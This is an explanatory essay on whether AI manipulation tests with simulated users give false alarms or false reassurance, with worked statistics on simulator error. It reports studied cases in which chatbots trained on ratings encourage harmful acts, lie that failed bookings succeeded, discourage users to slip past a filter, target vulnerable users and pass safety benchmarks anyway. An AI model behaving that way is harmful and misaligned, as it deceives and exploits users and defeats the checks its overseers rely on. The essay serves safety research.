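# When AI policies exploit flaws in simulated users instead of real human weaknesses

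## What simulated users are and how a manipulation test can go wrong

A user simulator, or user model, is a program that stands in for a person by producing responses to an AI system's outputs, such as skipping an artist in a music app or replying to a chatbot. Developers use simulators to evaluate a system without taking up real users' time and to produce training data, as described in Balog and Zhai's (2025) survey, *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*. Researchers also use them to test whether an AI system would learn to manipulate its users. But the system may succeed by exploiting a flaw in the simulator that no person shares, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also fail because the simulator lacks a weakness that people have, which makes it look safer than it is.

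### Why a system can gain by changing its users

Many of these systems learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Nobody tells the system what it should have done instead, according to *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* in Communications of the ACM. After many rounds, the system has a policy, the rule by which an AI system chooses its next output or action.

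In chess the reward comes from the rules of the game, which no move can change. When the reward comes from people (a thumbs-up, a purchase, another hour of watching), the system's outputs can affect the people who provide it. The system can earn more by serving users better or by making them easier to please, more predictable or slower to leave, and the number it receives is the same either way. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe a video service that draws viewers into a very long series, so that they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up ratings. They see imperfect feedback as the root of the problem and expect it to appear whatever the training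 method.

Carroll and colleagues informally say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward during training. The strength of the incentive depends on how much power the system has over people and how far into the future its training counts rewards. A recommender cannot get anyone addicted in a single step, but it might over hundreds of steps. Even with an incentive to manipulate, a system may never find a manipulative strategy if it has too little data or training, or if it settles early on another strategy that earns enough reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular system would find one.

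### Why the experiments use simulated people

The most direct experiment would let a system learn by trial and error on real people and count how many it hurt, which no ethics board should allow. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible. They instead measured milder effects in 10,101 participants: changes in stated belief and willingness to make small commitments, some of them with money. Their model followed written instructions about which side to argue and did not learn from participants' reactions. The study therefore measures what a model can do to people when prompted, but not what it would learn to do from their reactions.

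Simulated users also make it practical to run many trials quickly. Learning by trial and error requires them, and Williams and colleagues prepared about 128,000 different opening situations for their chatbots. Even harmless tests on live users have drawbacks. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) lists several for the screen where new YouTube Music users pick artists they like. A bad version annoys people and may drive them off, statistically significant results can take a long time to emerge, and each user signs up only once, so the service can't retry a failed sign-up screen on the same new user. A simulated new user can repeat the sign-up ten thousand times, under conditions that differ in only one detail.

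These are good reasons to use simulators, but they are less help in deciding how far to trust them. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) reasonably argues that a simulator can be useful without being perfect, and Hsu and colleagues ask only that theirs be faithful enough to tell which of two algorithms would do better with real users. That standard seems right for choosing between sign-up screens. A manipulation test needs a simulator that has people's weaknesses and no extra ones of its own, which is harder to achieve. This has to hold even for unusual behaviour that ordinary use rarely reaches but trial and error may well reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is cautious about simulated social experiments in general, treating them as a way to generate hypotheses and pre-test ideas before field experiments.

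### The kinds of user simulator

Researchers have built these programs in at least five ways.

- Hand-written rules are the oldest approach. *Evaluating Contrastive Feedback for Effective User Simulations* (2025) describes simulated searchers that give up after a set number of irrelevant documents.
- Models fitted to click logs learn from records of past sessions. Hsu and colleagues' simulated newcomer makes two choices for each artist on the screen: select or skip, and stay or leave.
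- Cognitive models come from psychology, and in *Models that learn how humans learn* such a model is a mathematical function that takes a person's past choices and rewards and predicts the next choice. Psychologists tune it until its predictions match what people did in experiments.
- A role-playing simulator is a general language model (the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT) prompted to act as a user, for instance as a customer who wants to return a kettle.
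- A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on what real users wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, made one called UserLM by training on the human side of some 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT.

These categories overlap. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur is therefore both a cognitive model and a fine-tuned one.

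How a simulator was built suggests where it will be wrong. Hand-written rules include only the weaknesses their author thought of. A model fitted to logs reflects only how people responded to the systems running at the time, so it may predict badly when a new policy shows users something else. Statisticians call this change in inputs covariate shift. Hsu and colleagues tried to limit the problem by collecting logs under several policies. That helps with new policies that resemble the old ones, but a manipulative policy may resemble none of them. Cognitive models are mostly based on participants choosing between options in a laboratory task. UserLM is based on people who came to ChatGPT wanting something, which is a different situation from having something sold to them.

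Role-playing simulators have a more specific problem. They run on models trained to be helpful assistants, and they stay helpful when they play the user. Naous and colleagues found, to their surprise, that better assistants made worse simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found the simulators too cooperative.

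*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) has evidence that it matters for manipulation if a simulated user is a bit too nice, at least in sales. Chen used 2,790 real conversations between a language-model sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a role-playing simulator everything said so far, asked it for the customer's next message, and had a separate language model classify both that message and the real customer's. The simulator came close to matching customers who went on to pay, but it was far too willing when it played those who did not. Among the latter, 25.1% of the real replies showed resistance, against 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were weighing the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the simulator that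 it was free to lose interest reduced the average error, mostly by making it too cold when it played customers who did buy.

This preprint has one author, covers one service, and relies on a language model's labels, although the result held when Chen used a labelling model from another family. Chen also did not train a sales agent against the simulator. The results suggest that such training would encourage pressure, since pressure looks more effective on these simulated customers than on the real ones.

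### What counts as manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a definition of manipulation might draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Manipulation does not have to be hidden, although many definitions require it to be. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of a guilt trip, whose target may see exactly what is happening and give in anyway. Openly pressuring a tired customer can count as manipulation for the same reason.

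Whether a system influenced someone and whether it harmed them are separate questions. It influenced them if they behaved differently from how they would have otherwise, and harmed them if they ended up worse off. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ-donor forms, where changing the default option greatly increases registrations through inertia, a result many people would call good. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. In their account, manipulation always involves process harm, because bypassing someone's judgement is wrong in itself, but it causes outcome harm only if the attempt works and goes against the person's interests.

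At most, a simulator can give direct evidence of influence. A simulated customer that "buys" has no savings to lose and no judgement to bypass. Researchers therefore have to judge the method by reading the AI system's messages, and the harm by asking what a real person in the same position would have lost.

### The four cases

A hypothetical online shop illustrates how the errors arise. The shop wants to know whether its chat assistant would learn to manipulate customers, so the developer trains the assistant by reinforcement learning against a simulated customer, with one point of reward for every sale.

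The simulated customer buys whenever the assistant repeats the phrase "a wise choice" three times. Real people find the repetition irritating. The customer's reaction is a simulator artifact, a response pattern that real people don't share.

When real customers are tired late at night and the assistant keeps messaging them about an offer that ends at midnight, a fair number buy things they would have refused in the morning. This is a genuine susceptibility, meaning a way in which real people can be influenced, whether or not a simulator reproduces it. It is also an omitted vulnerability because this simulator, whose customer has no clock and never gets tired, does not reproduce it.

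Falsely claiming that only two items remain works on both the simulated customer and people, while writing in capital letters works on neither.

| | People have the weakness | People do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| **The simulator has it** | Correct warning: "only two left" sells to both | False alarm: the repeated phrase sells only to the simulated customer |
| **The simulator lacks it** | False reassurance: late-night pressure sells only to people | Correct all-clear: capital letters sell to neither |

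A manipulation test raises a false alarm when it finds manipulation that depends on an artifact of the simulated users and would not occur with people. This wastes effort and may make people doubt the next warning. If the test finds no manipulation only because the simulated users lack a vulnerability that real people have, the result is false reassurance. This is worse for customers, because the shop then releases the assistant.

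One project can produce both errors. The phrase works every time on the simulated users, so the assistant learns to rely on it, and the developer reports that the assistant has learned to manipulate customers. Someone then notices how strange the trick is, and the developer repairs the simulator, adds a filter against false claims about stock, and trains the assistant again. The new test finds no manipulation. The shop releases the assistant and lets it keep learning from real sales, and within weeks it learns the midnight tactic. The first report was right that an assistant trained this way will learn to manipulate, but its evidence came from a flaw in the simulator and did not support that conclusion. The table classifies individual weaknesses, so it cannot be used to judge a whole system.

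Suppose that 10% of customers buy without any special tactic, both in the simulation and in the shop. The repeated phrase raises this share to 90% in the simulation and to 11% among people. The reality gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the world, is then 79 percentage points. The transfer ratio is the effect in people divided by the effect in the simulator, each measured as the change from its no-influence baseline. Here it is 1 point divided by 80, or about 0.01, so almost none of the effect carries over to people. If the false claim about stock raises the share to 30% in the simulation and 20% among people, its transfer ratio is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5.

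Late-night pressure raises sales to 25% among people but leaves them at 10% in the simulation, so the transfer ratio would be 15 divided by zero, which is undefined. A transfer ratio can expose an artifact, but it cannot measure a vulnerability that the simulator omits. A researcher who tests on people only the tactics that worked in simulation will never find such a vulnerability.

Real weaknesses are also less clear-cut than the table, because they come in degrees and vary between people. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Williams and colleagues report that their chatbots learned to single out susceptible users even when these made up only 2% of the simulated population. "People have the weakness" may therefore mean that one customer in fifty has it, and a test on average customers could easily miss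 that.

The simulation alone shows which row of the table a tactic belongs to, but finding the column takes evidence about people. Until someone has that evidence, a simulated finding of manipulation is an existence proof, meaning it shows that manipulation can happen under stated assumptions, but not how likely or large it is in the world. For the shop, the first run proves that training for sales will find and use a customer's fixed weakness if there is one, which is worth knowing even though the weakness was a bug. The second run shows only that one round of training against one simulated customer did not turn up a trick.

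## Studies that find manipulation using simulated users only

Several research groups have run versions of the online-shop experiment without human participants. They built a weakness into a simulated user, rewarded a system for something the weakness made easier to get, and looked at what the system learned. Each group assumed the weakness, so its only finding was what the system did with it.

### Recommenders that changed what people liked

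The early studies concern recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos a person sees. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning algorithm starts to change people's tastes without its designers intending it.

The researchers started with small tests that contain no users. In one, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and costs a full point in the next. A program trained only to maximize its score in the current round should therefore defect every time, and programs under ordinary training mostly did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many copies learn in parallel and an outer program regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs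 often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for more later, even though nobody had given them a longer-term goal. Copies that had been cooperating were in a better position when the outer program compared scores, so they survived.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site whose readers could be influenced in two ways. Seeing an article on a topic always made readers more interested in that topic, and how often they came back depended on how much the top article interested them. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The readership narrowed faster too, typically to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

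Krueger and colleagues stress that tastes in this simulation change "by construction", whatever the recommender does. They found that population-based training made the change larger than ordinary training did, even with the same measure of success, but only when the recommenders were fairly accurate. Below about 60% accuracy, it caused less change than ordinary training. They also tried rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the small tests but not on the simulated news site.

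*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) represents a simulated reader with just three numbers, which are the chances of clicking on a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article. A strongly left-wing reader starts at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for each of the others. Whenever partisan readers see an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles goes up on average, to a maximum of 75%. Research on real social media users inspired this rule, though Kasirzadeh and Evans call their version greatly simplified. The recommender earns one point per click over 30 recommendations.

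The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-wing reader, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to infer the reader's politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the reader seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the reader was now more likely to click on. It reversed the strategy for right-wing readers, and it also used the strategy on partisan readers it had not encountered in training. It showed the centrist, whom the polarisation rule did not affect, articles that matched their original tastes. The researchers wrote the rule, but the recommender learned on its own whom it applied to and when to use it.

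It is less clear how many extra clicks the manipulative strategy gained. A crude comparison policy, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. But the comparison policy would also polarise partisan readers slightly by accident, since its random phase would show each of them about three opposing articles. The similar results therefore do not show how many clicks a recommender could get without polarising anyone.

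Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much a recommender harms users by changing their tastes. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle. They assumed, following an economic theory, that users drift towards tastes that suit what they expect to be offered. They also made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near either of two points on the circle, so that a recommender could score higher by moving users' tastes there.

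A recommender trained for long-term engagement concentrated simulated users' tastes around one spot. It scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a recommender that looked only one step ahead. When the researchers scored the chosen items by the tastes users had at the start, the long-term recommender got −0.08 and the one-step recommender got 1.99. The long-term recommender's users were engaging with items that would have been worth almost nothing to them at the start. Adding a penalty for shifting tastes lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the score based on original tastes to 6.21.

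In the same study, the researchers also fitted a second user model to records of their simulated users' choices, because in practice nobody knows the true rules by which tastes change. They trained recommenders on the fitted model and tested them on the original simulated users, who stood in for real people. The score combined engagement as judged by users' current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The fitted model predicted a score of 15.15 for the recommender with the penalty, which scored 15.52 on the original users, and 7.17 for the one without it, which scored 3.36. The fitted model therefore ranked the two correctly, but its prediction was about right for the recommender that mostly left users' tastes alone and far too high for the one that changed them.

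### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues replaced these numerical users with language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta that already behaved well in almost all of their tests. In each round, the chatbot held many one- or two-turn conversations, and a second language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and started the next round with the updated chatbot.

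They built four kinds of conversation, each with its own weakness in the user or the user's situation.

| Conversation | What the researchers assumed | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user is drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or theft | The user rates encouragement highly | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails | The user cannot see the failure and dislikes hearing about it | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
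| Advice: the user is unsure about trying something risky | Users who go ahead have a good experience and then rate the chatbot higher | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics: the user asks a question that reveals an opinion | The user rates agreement highly | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considers selling medicine from her workplace to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and tells her to watch the inventory so nobody notices. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

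This outcome was not guaranteed, even with users who reward bad advice, because the training method can only reinforce replies that the chatbot happens to produce, and a safety-trained chatbot seldom encourages theft. Training had to build on small differences between replies that were mostly harmless. The researchers also tried longer conversations, of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible but untested.

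### How the chatbots found the vulnerable users

In those runs, every simulated user was exploitable. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. They therefore mixed vulnerable users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, with users who did not. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which implied that the vulnerable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and described the others as independent. This is the experiment in which the chatbot learned to target 2% of users while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

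One objection is that the chatbot didn't need to discover which users were vulnerable, because the notes described them with words like "gullible". The researchers shared this concern and ran several variations in which half the users were vulnerable.

In one variation, the only clue to which users were vulnerable was their favourite colour. Vulnerable users liked red, for example wearing a lucky red armband, and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful, and so slower to discover that bad advice was rewarded.

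In another experiment, vulnerable users and other users opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. This is strong evidence that the chatbot did not need a label to target vulnerable users. But half the users were vulnerable, and Williams and colleagues expect the percentages to change with that share. They did not show that a chatbot could identify vulnerable users without an advance clue if only one user in fifty were vulnerable.

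As the 20% also shows, when a chatbot cannot tell its users apart, some of the harm reaches people who never rewarded it. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies this in chatbots trained to be empathetic. When users' traits were visible, training on a mixed population produced targeting much like that in the 2024 study. When the chatbot could not see what users wanted, which is the default in this kind of training, it became more likely to endorse every user's behaviour. It could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who were not, but its threshold for taking a user's side was lower. The change affected even users who explicitly asked for the opposite. Hiding personal details from a chatbot may therefore prevent targeting but spread the harm to more people.

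Chatbots can also target vulnerable people without being trained on ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines what language models do when a business deploying them gives them a goal to push. Of 15 models, 14 pushed the goal and 12 targeted customers who had disclosed distress or financial strain. Two GPT models showed no significant targeting, so it is avoidable. The models that did target these customers had not learned to do so from customers' reactions, which suggests that training on simulated users may often strengthen an ability that a model already has. That would help to explain why the chatbots of 2024 learned so quickly.

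### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data.

The other was to have OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter missed many such replies, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the error and that hiding it counted as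 deception.

Later work supports the suspicion that a general-purpose model makes a poor filter. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* reports that language models not trained for the task reached at most 62% accuracy in telling exploitative sales pushes from others. Trained detectors reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also had the customer's message. They did worse on a type of vulnerability missing from their training data, which is a serious weakness if a chatbot can find new ones.

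Standard safety tests were little help either. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety training even improved some scores, which would have led a developer who relied on these benchmarks to conclude that the training had worked. The chatbot still harmed vulnerable users in therapy conversations.

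### How realistic the simulated users were

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their design are artificial. Real booking tools do not fail every time, and risky choices do not reliably lead to good experiences and better ratings. The researchers did not use real users, partly because of the cost of repeatedly deploying each new version and partly for ethical reasons. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it would.

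The researchers' main defence is that the simulated users need to resemble only a few real ones. People may like having their views confirmed, give a rating before the consequences of bad advice appear, or be unable to see what a chatbot did behind the scenes. The targeting result suggests that a chatbot could find the users who give this kind of feedback even if they are a small minority. The argument is strongest for therapy, where the researchers tested mixed populations. It also works reasonably well for booking, since no customer can see a hidden error. For risky advice, the researchers assume that the therapy result would also apply.

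A language model told to behave like a gullible gambler may reward different words from those that would sway a real one. In three of the four settings, the ratings came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the starting point for the main chatbots. GPT-4o-mini then judged most of the harmful behaviour. Some of what the chatbots learned may therefore be suited to language models rather than people, and the experiment cannot show how much.

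El and Zou (2025) are more optimistic. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a study of language models competing for audiences, they see substantial promise in training on simulated users. They cite work in which language models predicted the results of scientific experiments with high accuracy and reproduced aspects of human thinking. This is a fair reason to try the method, but a model that predicts how an average participant will respond can still be wrong about the unusual people or messages that a manipulative chatbot would seek out.

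### Whether the results were built in

Critics can object that the researchers built the result into these studies by making users exploitable and rewarding a system for exploiting them. There is a good deal of truth in this. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which their recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not share this property. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot could earn the maximum reward in their mixed population only by treating the two kinds of user differently, which made targeting the best strategy from the start.

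But a system does not always find the best strategy, so the experiments could have turned out otherwise, and parts of them did. Krueger and colleagues' weaker recommenders gained nothing from changing their readers. Williams and colleagues' chatbots struggled to tell users apart when the clues were faint and the conversation lasted only one turn, but managed it easily with a second turn. Nobody told Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender to show left-wing readers right-wing articles first. A simple training method found a rewarding minority of 2%, even though it started from a chatbot with safety training. That is a discovery about learning, whether or not the simulated minority resembles real people.

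The evidence that the chatbot discovered concealment on its own is weaker. The setup nearly guaranteed that it would lie about bookings, because the simulated customer could not see the error and gave the chatbot a lower rating for mentioning it. The shift from lying to discouragement is better evidence, since no one had suggested that way around the filter. The chatbot could get clean benchmark scores without trying to hide anything, because a chatbot that misbehaves only with gullible users will look harmless on a test that doesn't include such users.

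Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It sometimes planned to leave out the dangers of a drug, and it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and they describe the prompt they used to get it as very extreme. None of this shows that the chatbot was trying to avoid detection.

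Simulated users can also have weaknesses that nobody deliberately built into them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Some of them know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how far to trust it. They become convinced of false things much less often than users who suspect nothing, but it still happens, especially when the chatbot flatters too little to arouse suspicion. The researchers set the rate of sycophancy by hand, so the study cannot show whether a chatbot would learn to flatter at the most effective rate.

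## Why optimisation finds a simulator's errors

Training keeps whatever strategies score highest, and a strategy can score highly either because it works on people or because the simulator overestimates how well it works on them. A system therefore doesn't come across a simulator's unintended weaknesses only by luck, which makes those weaknesses matter more.

Here h denotes the real people a system will deal with, and ĥ ("h-hat") denotes the simulator that stands in for them. J(π, h) is the average payoff that a policy π would earn with real people, and J(π, ĥ) is its average payoff with the simulator. In the online shop, the payoff is the share of customers who buy. The policy of repeating "a wise choice" had a J(π, ĥ) of 90% but a J(π, h) of 11%. The developer can compute J(π, ĥ) for thousands of policies but can measure J(π, h) for very few, and so picks the policy with the highest J(π,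 ĥ).

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the simulator is right on average, so that for any policy π the developer names in advance, the average of J(π, ĥ) equals the policy's true payoff. This does not hold for the winner, the policy that scores highest in the simulator. Let π* be the policy that is truly best for people. The winner always scores at least as high as π* in the simulator, so its average score is at least the true payoff of π*. No policy has a higher true payoff than π*, so the winner's score is too high on average, unless the errors are too small ever to change which policy wins.

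Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and studied it in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. If three options are worth exactly the same and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the highest estimate will on average be 0.85 too high, even though none of the three estimates was biased. The effect weakens only slowly when one option really is better. When the true values are one unit apart, the chosen option's estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler first published the 0.54 figure as 0.22 and corrected it the following year (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

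Roboticists measure the same effect with a quantity called simulation optimisation bias, which the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces to a 2018 paper by Muratore and colleagues. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the average simulated score of the policy that does best in simulation, minus the true score of the policy that is truly best. Their simulator is a random sample of worlds that differ in mass, friction and other physical properties, and they prove that the bias is never negative and does not grow as the sample gets larger. Their example is someone in a catapult who may be on Mars or Venus and wants to fly as low as possible on average. If most of the sampled launches happen to be on Mars, the spring setting that looks best will be fitted too closely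 to Mars.

The proof assumes that the real world comes from the same range of worlds as the sample. This is a strong assumption when the "worlds" are people. Even a sample of a million simulated customers would not satisfy it if none of them could get tired, as real customers can.

### How much of the score is real

A worked example shows how large the bias can get. Suppose the shop's developer tries a number of sales strategies. Their true effects on the share of customers who buy have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The simulator adds an error to each effect, and these errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The effects and errors are all independent and normally distributed.

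Variance is the standard deviation squared, and the variances of independent quantities add. The simulated effects therefore have a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.16 points. The largest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. Multiplying by 3.16 gives the winning strategy's average simulated effect, about 4.9 points for ten strategies and 10.2 for 1,000.

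The best estimate of a strategy's true effect is a tenth of its simulated effect. An error with a variance of 9 behaves exactly like the sum of nine independent errors with a variance of 1, so a simulated effect is the sum of ten independent parts, each with a variance of 1, and one of them is the true effect. If we know only the total, we have no reason to attribute more of it to one part than to another, so we estimate each part as a tenth of the total. This fraction, called the shrinkage factor, is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the simulated ones, here 1/(1 + 9) = 1/10. It applies to the winner as well, because the other strategies' scores carry no information about the winner's true effect.

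| Strategies tried | Winner's effect in simulation | Winner's true effect | True effect of the best strategy tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 points | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.9 points | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 points | 1.0 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 strategies, the simulation overstates the winner's effect by 9.2 points. By Muratore and colleagues' definition, 7.0 of these points are simulation optimisation bias, the gap between the winner's simulated effect (10.2) and the best strategy's real effect (3.2). The developer loses the other 2.2 points by choosing the wrong strategy. About one winner in seven would put real customers off.

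The larger search was still worth doing because it doubled the winner's true effect, but the score became a less accurate guide to the size of that effect. A reported 10-point effect would sound alarming, but the true effect would average only 1 point.

Even this modest benefit depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes huge ones very rare. Suppose instead that one strategy in a thousand also triggers a bug in the simulator that adds 80 points to its score, much as the repeated phrase does. The chance of finding at least one such strategy rises from 1% in a search of ten to 63% in a search of 1,000, and it will then score highest almost regardless of its effect on people. The average true effect of the strategy chosen from 1,000 falls to about 0.4 points, slightly less than in the search of ten. When a simulator has rare but very large errors, searching harder can produce a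 worse policy as well as a more misleading score.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the bell-curve example, this means dividing every simulated effect by ten. The developer needs trials on people to find that factor, because the simulated scores give only the total variance of 10, not how much comes from real effects (1) and how much from simulator error (9). If the same factor applies to every strategy, dividing by it corrects the forecast but doesn't change which strategy ranks first.

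### When a simulator is accurate enough

The simulation lemma gives a condition under which a developer can search as hard as they like. Kearns and Singh introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) while studying how a system should explore an unfamiliar environment. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) restates the lemma and improves on it.

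The lemma concerns interactions with many steps, such as a long conversation. Rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, so roughly the first hundred steps matter and the highest possible total is 100. Let r be the simulator's largest error about the reward in any situation. Let p be the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next situation. If 31% of people leave after a certain message and the simulator has 30% leaving, the misplaced share for that message is 1%. Then for every policy π:

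|J(π, h) − J(π, ĥ)| ≤ r/(1 − γ) + γp/(1 − γ)²

The second term is squared because the simulator can make a wrong transition at any step, and that error can affect every later reward. Long interactions therefore require a very accurate simulator. If the simulator gets every reward right and misplaces at most 1% of probability at each step, the largest possible error is 0.9 out of 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, it is 99 out of 100, which rules out almost nothing.

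Lobel and Parr show that the original formula is too pessimistic because it keeps adding misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Their own formula gives the exact worst case, about 50 out of 100 for γ = 0.99, and they prove it can occur by constructing an example. In the shop, the equivalent is a simulated customer who stays forever and earns the assistant a point at every step, while each message drives away 1% of the real customers. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance of the conversation ending at each step, so another 1% roughly halves its expected length. Chen's role-playing customers understated resistance, which is closely related to leaving, by far more than one percentage point.

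The lemma can be extended to policies that a developer has optimised in the simulator. Let B be the bound on the right-hand side. The simulator can undervalue the best policy for real people by at most B and overvalue the policy that scores highest in simulation by at most B. With real people, the highest-scoring policy can therefore be worse than the best one by at most 2B. This holds however many policies the developer tries, because no search can find an error larger than B.

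### Why accuracy on logged data is not enough

The lemma requires r and p to be small in every situation that any policy could bring about. Developers usually check a much weaker condition, that the simulator predicts recorded behaviour well on average. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which a system can learn to reach repeatedly.

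Suppose that one message in a thousand in the shop's old chat logs repeats a compliment three times. The simulator is always wrong about how people react to these messages and always right about the others, so its average error on the logs is 0.1%. If an assistant learns to send only these messages, the average error rises to 100%, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

This is covariate shift, and the resulting mistakes are often called extrapolation errors because the model has to extend a pattern beyond the data it came from. The problem is especially severe here because the optimiser causes the shift. During training, the policy moves towards whatever earns more reward, including cases where the simulator overstates the reward, whereas in ordinary forecasting conditions may drift away from the data for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes.

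Testing the simulator on conversations held back from the logs does not help find these errors, because those conversations come from the same policy and the rare message is just as rare in them. Recording more conversations under that policy mainly improves the simulator where it was already accurate. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues' fitted user model was accurate only for the recommender that mostly did not change users' tastes.

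Dann and colleagues prove a version of the lemma that averages the simulator's one-step errors over the situations a policy visits, so errors elsewhere do no harm. To use the average over the logs instead, they have to multiply it by a coverage constant, κ, which limits how much more often any policy visits a situation than the logs do. In the compliment example, κ is at least 1,000. If a policy can reach a situation that never appears in the logs, no finite κ exists and there is no guarantee. This is the normal case for chatbots, because a chat assistant can write a practically unlimited number of messages that no salesperson ever sent.

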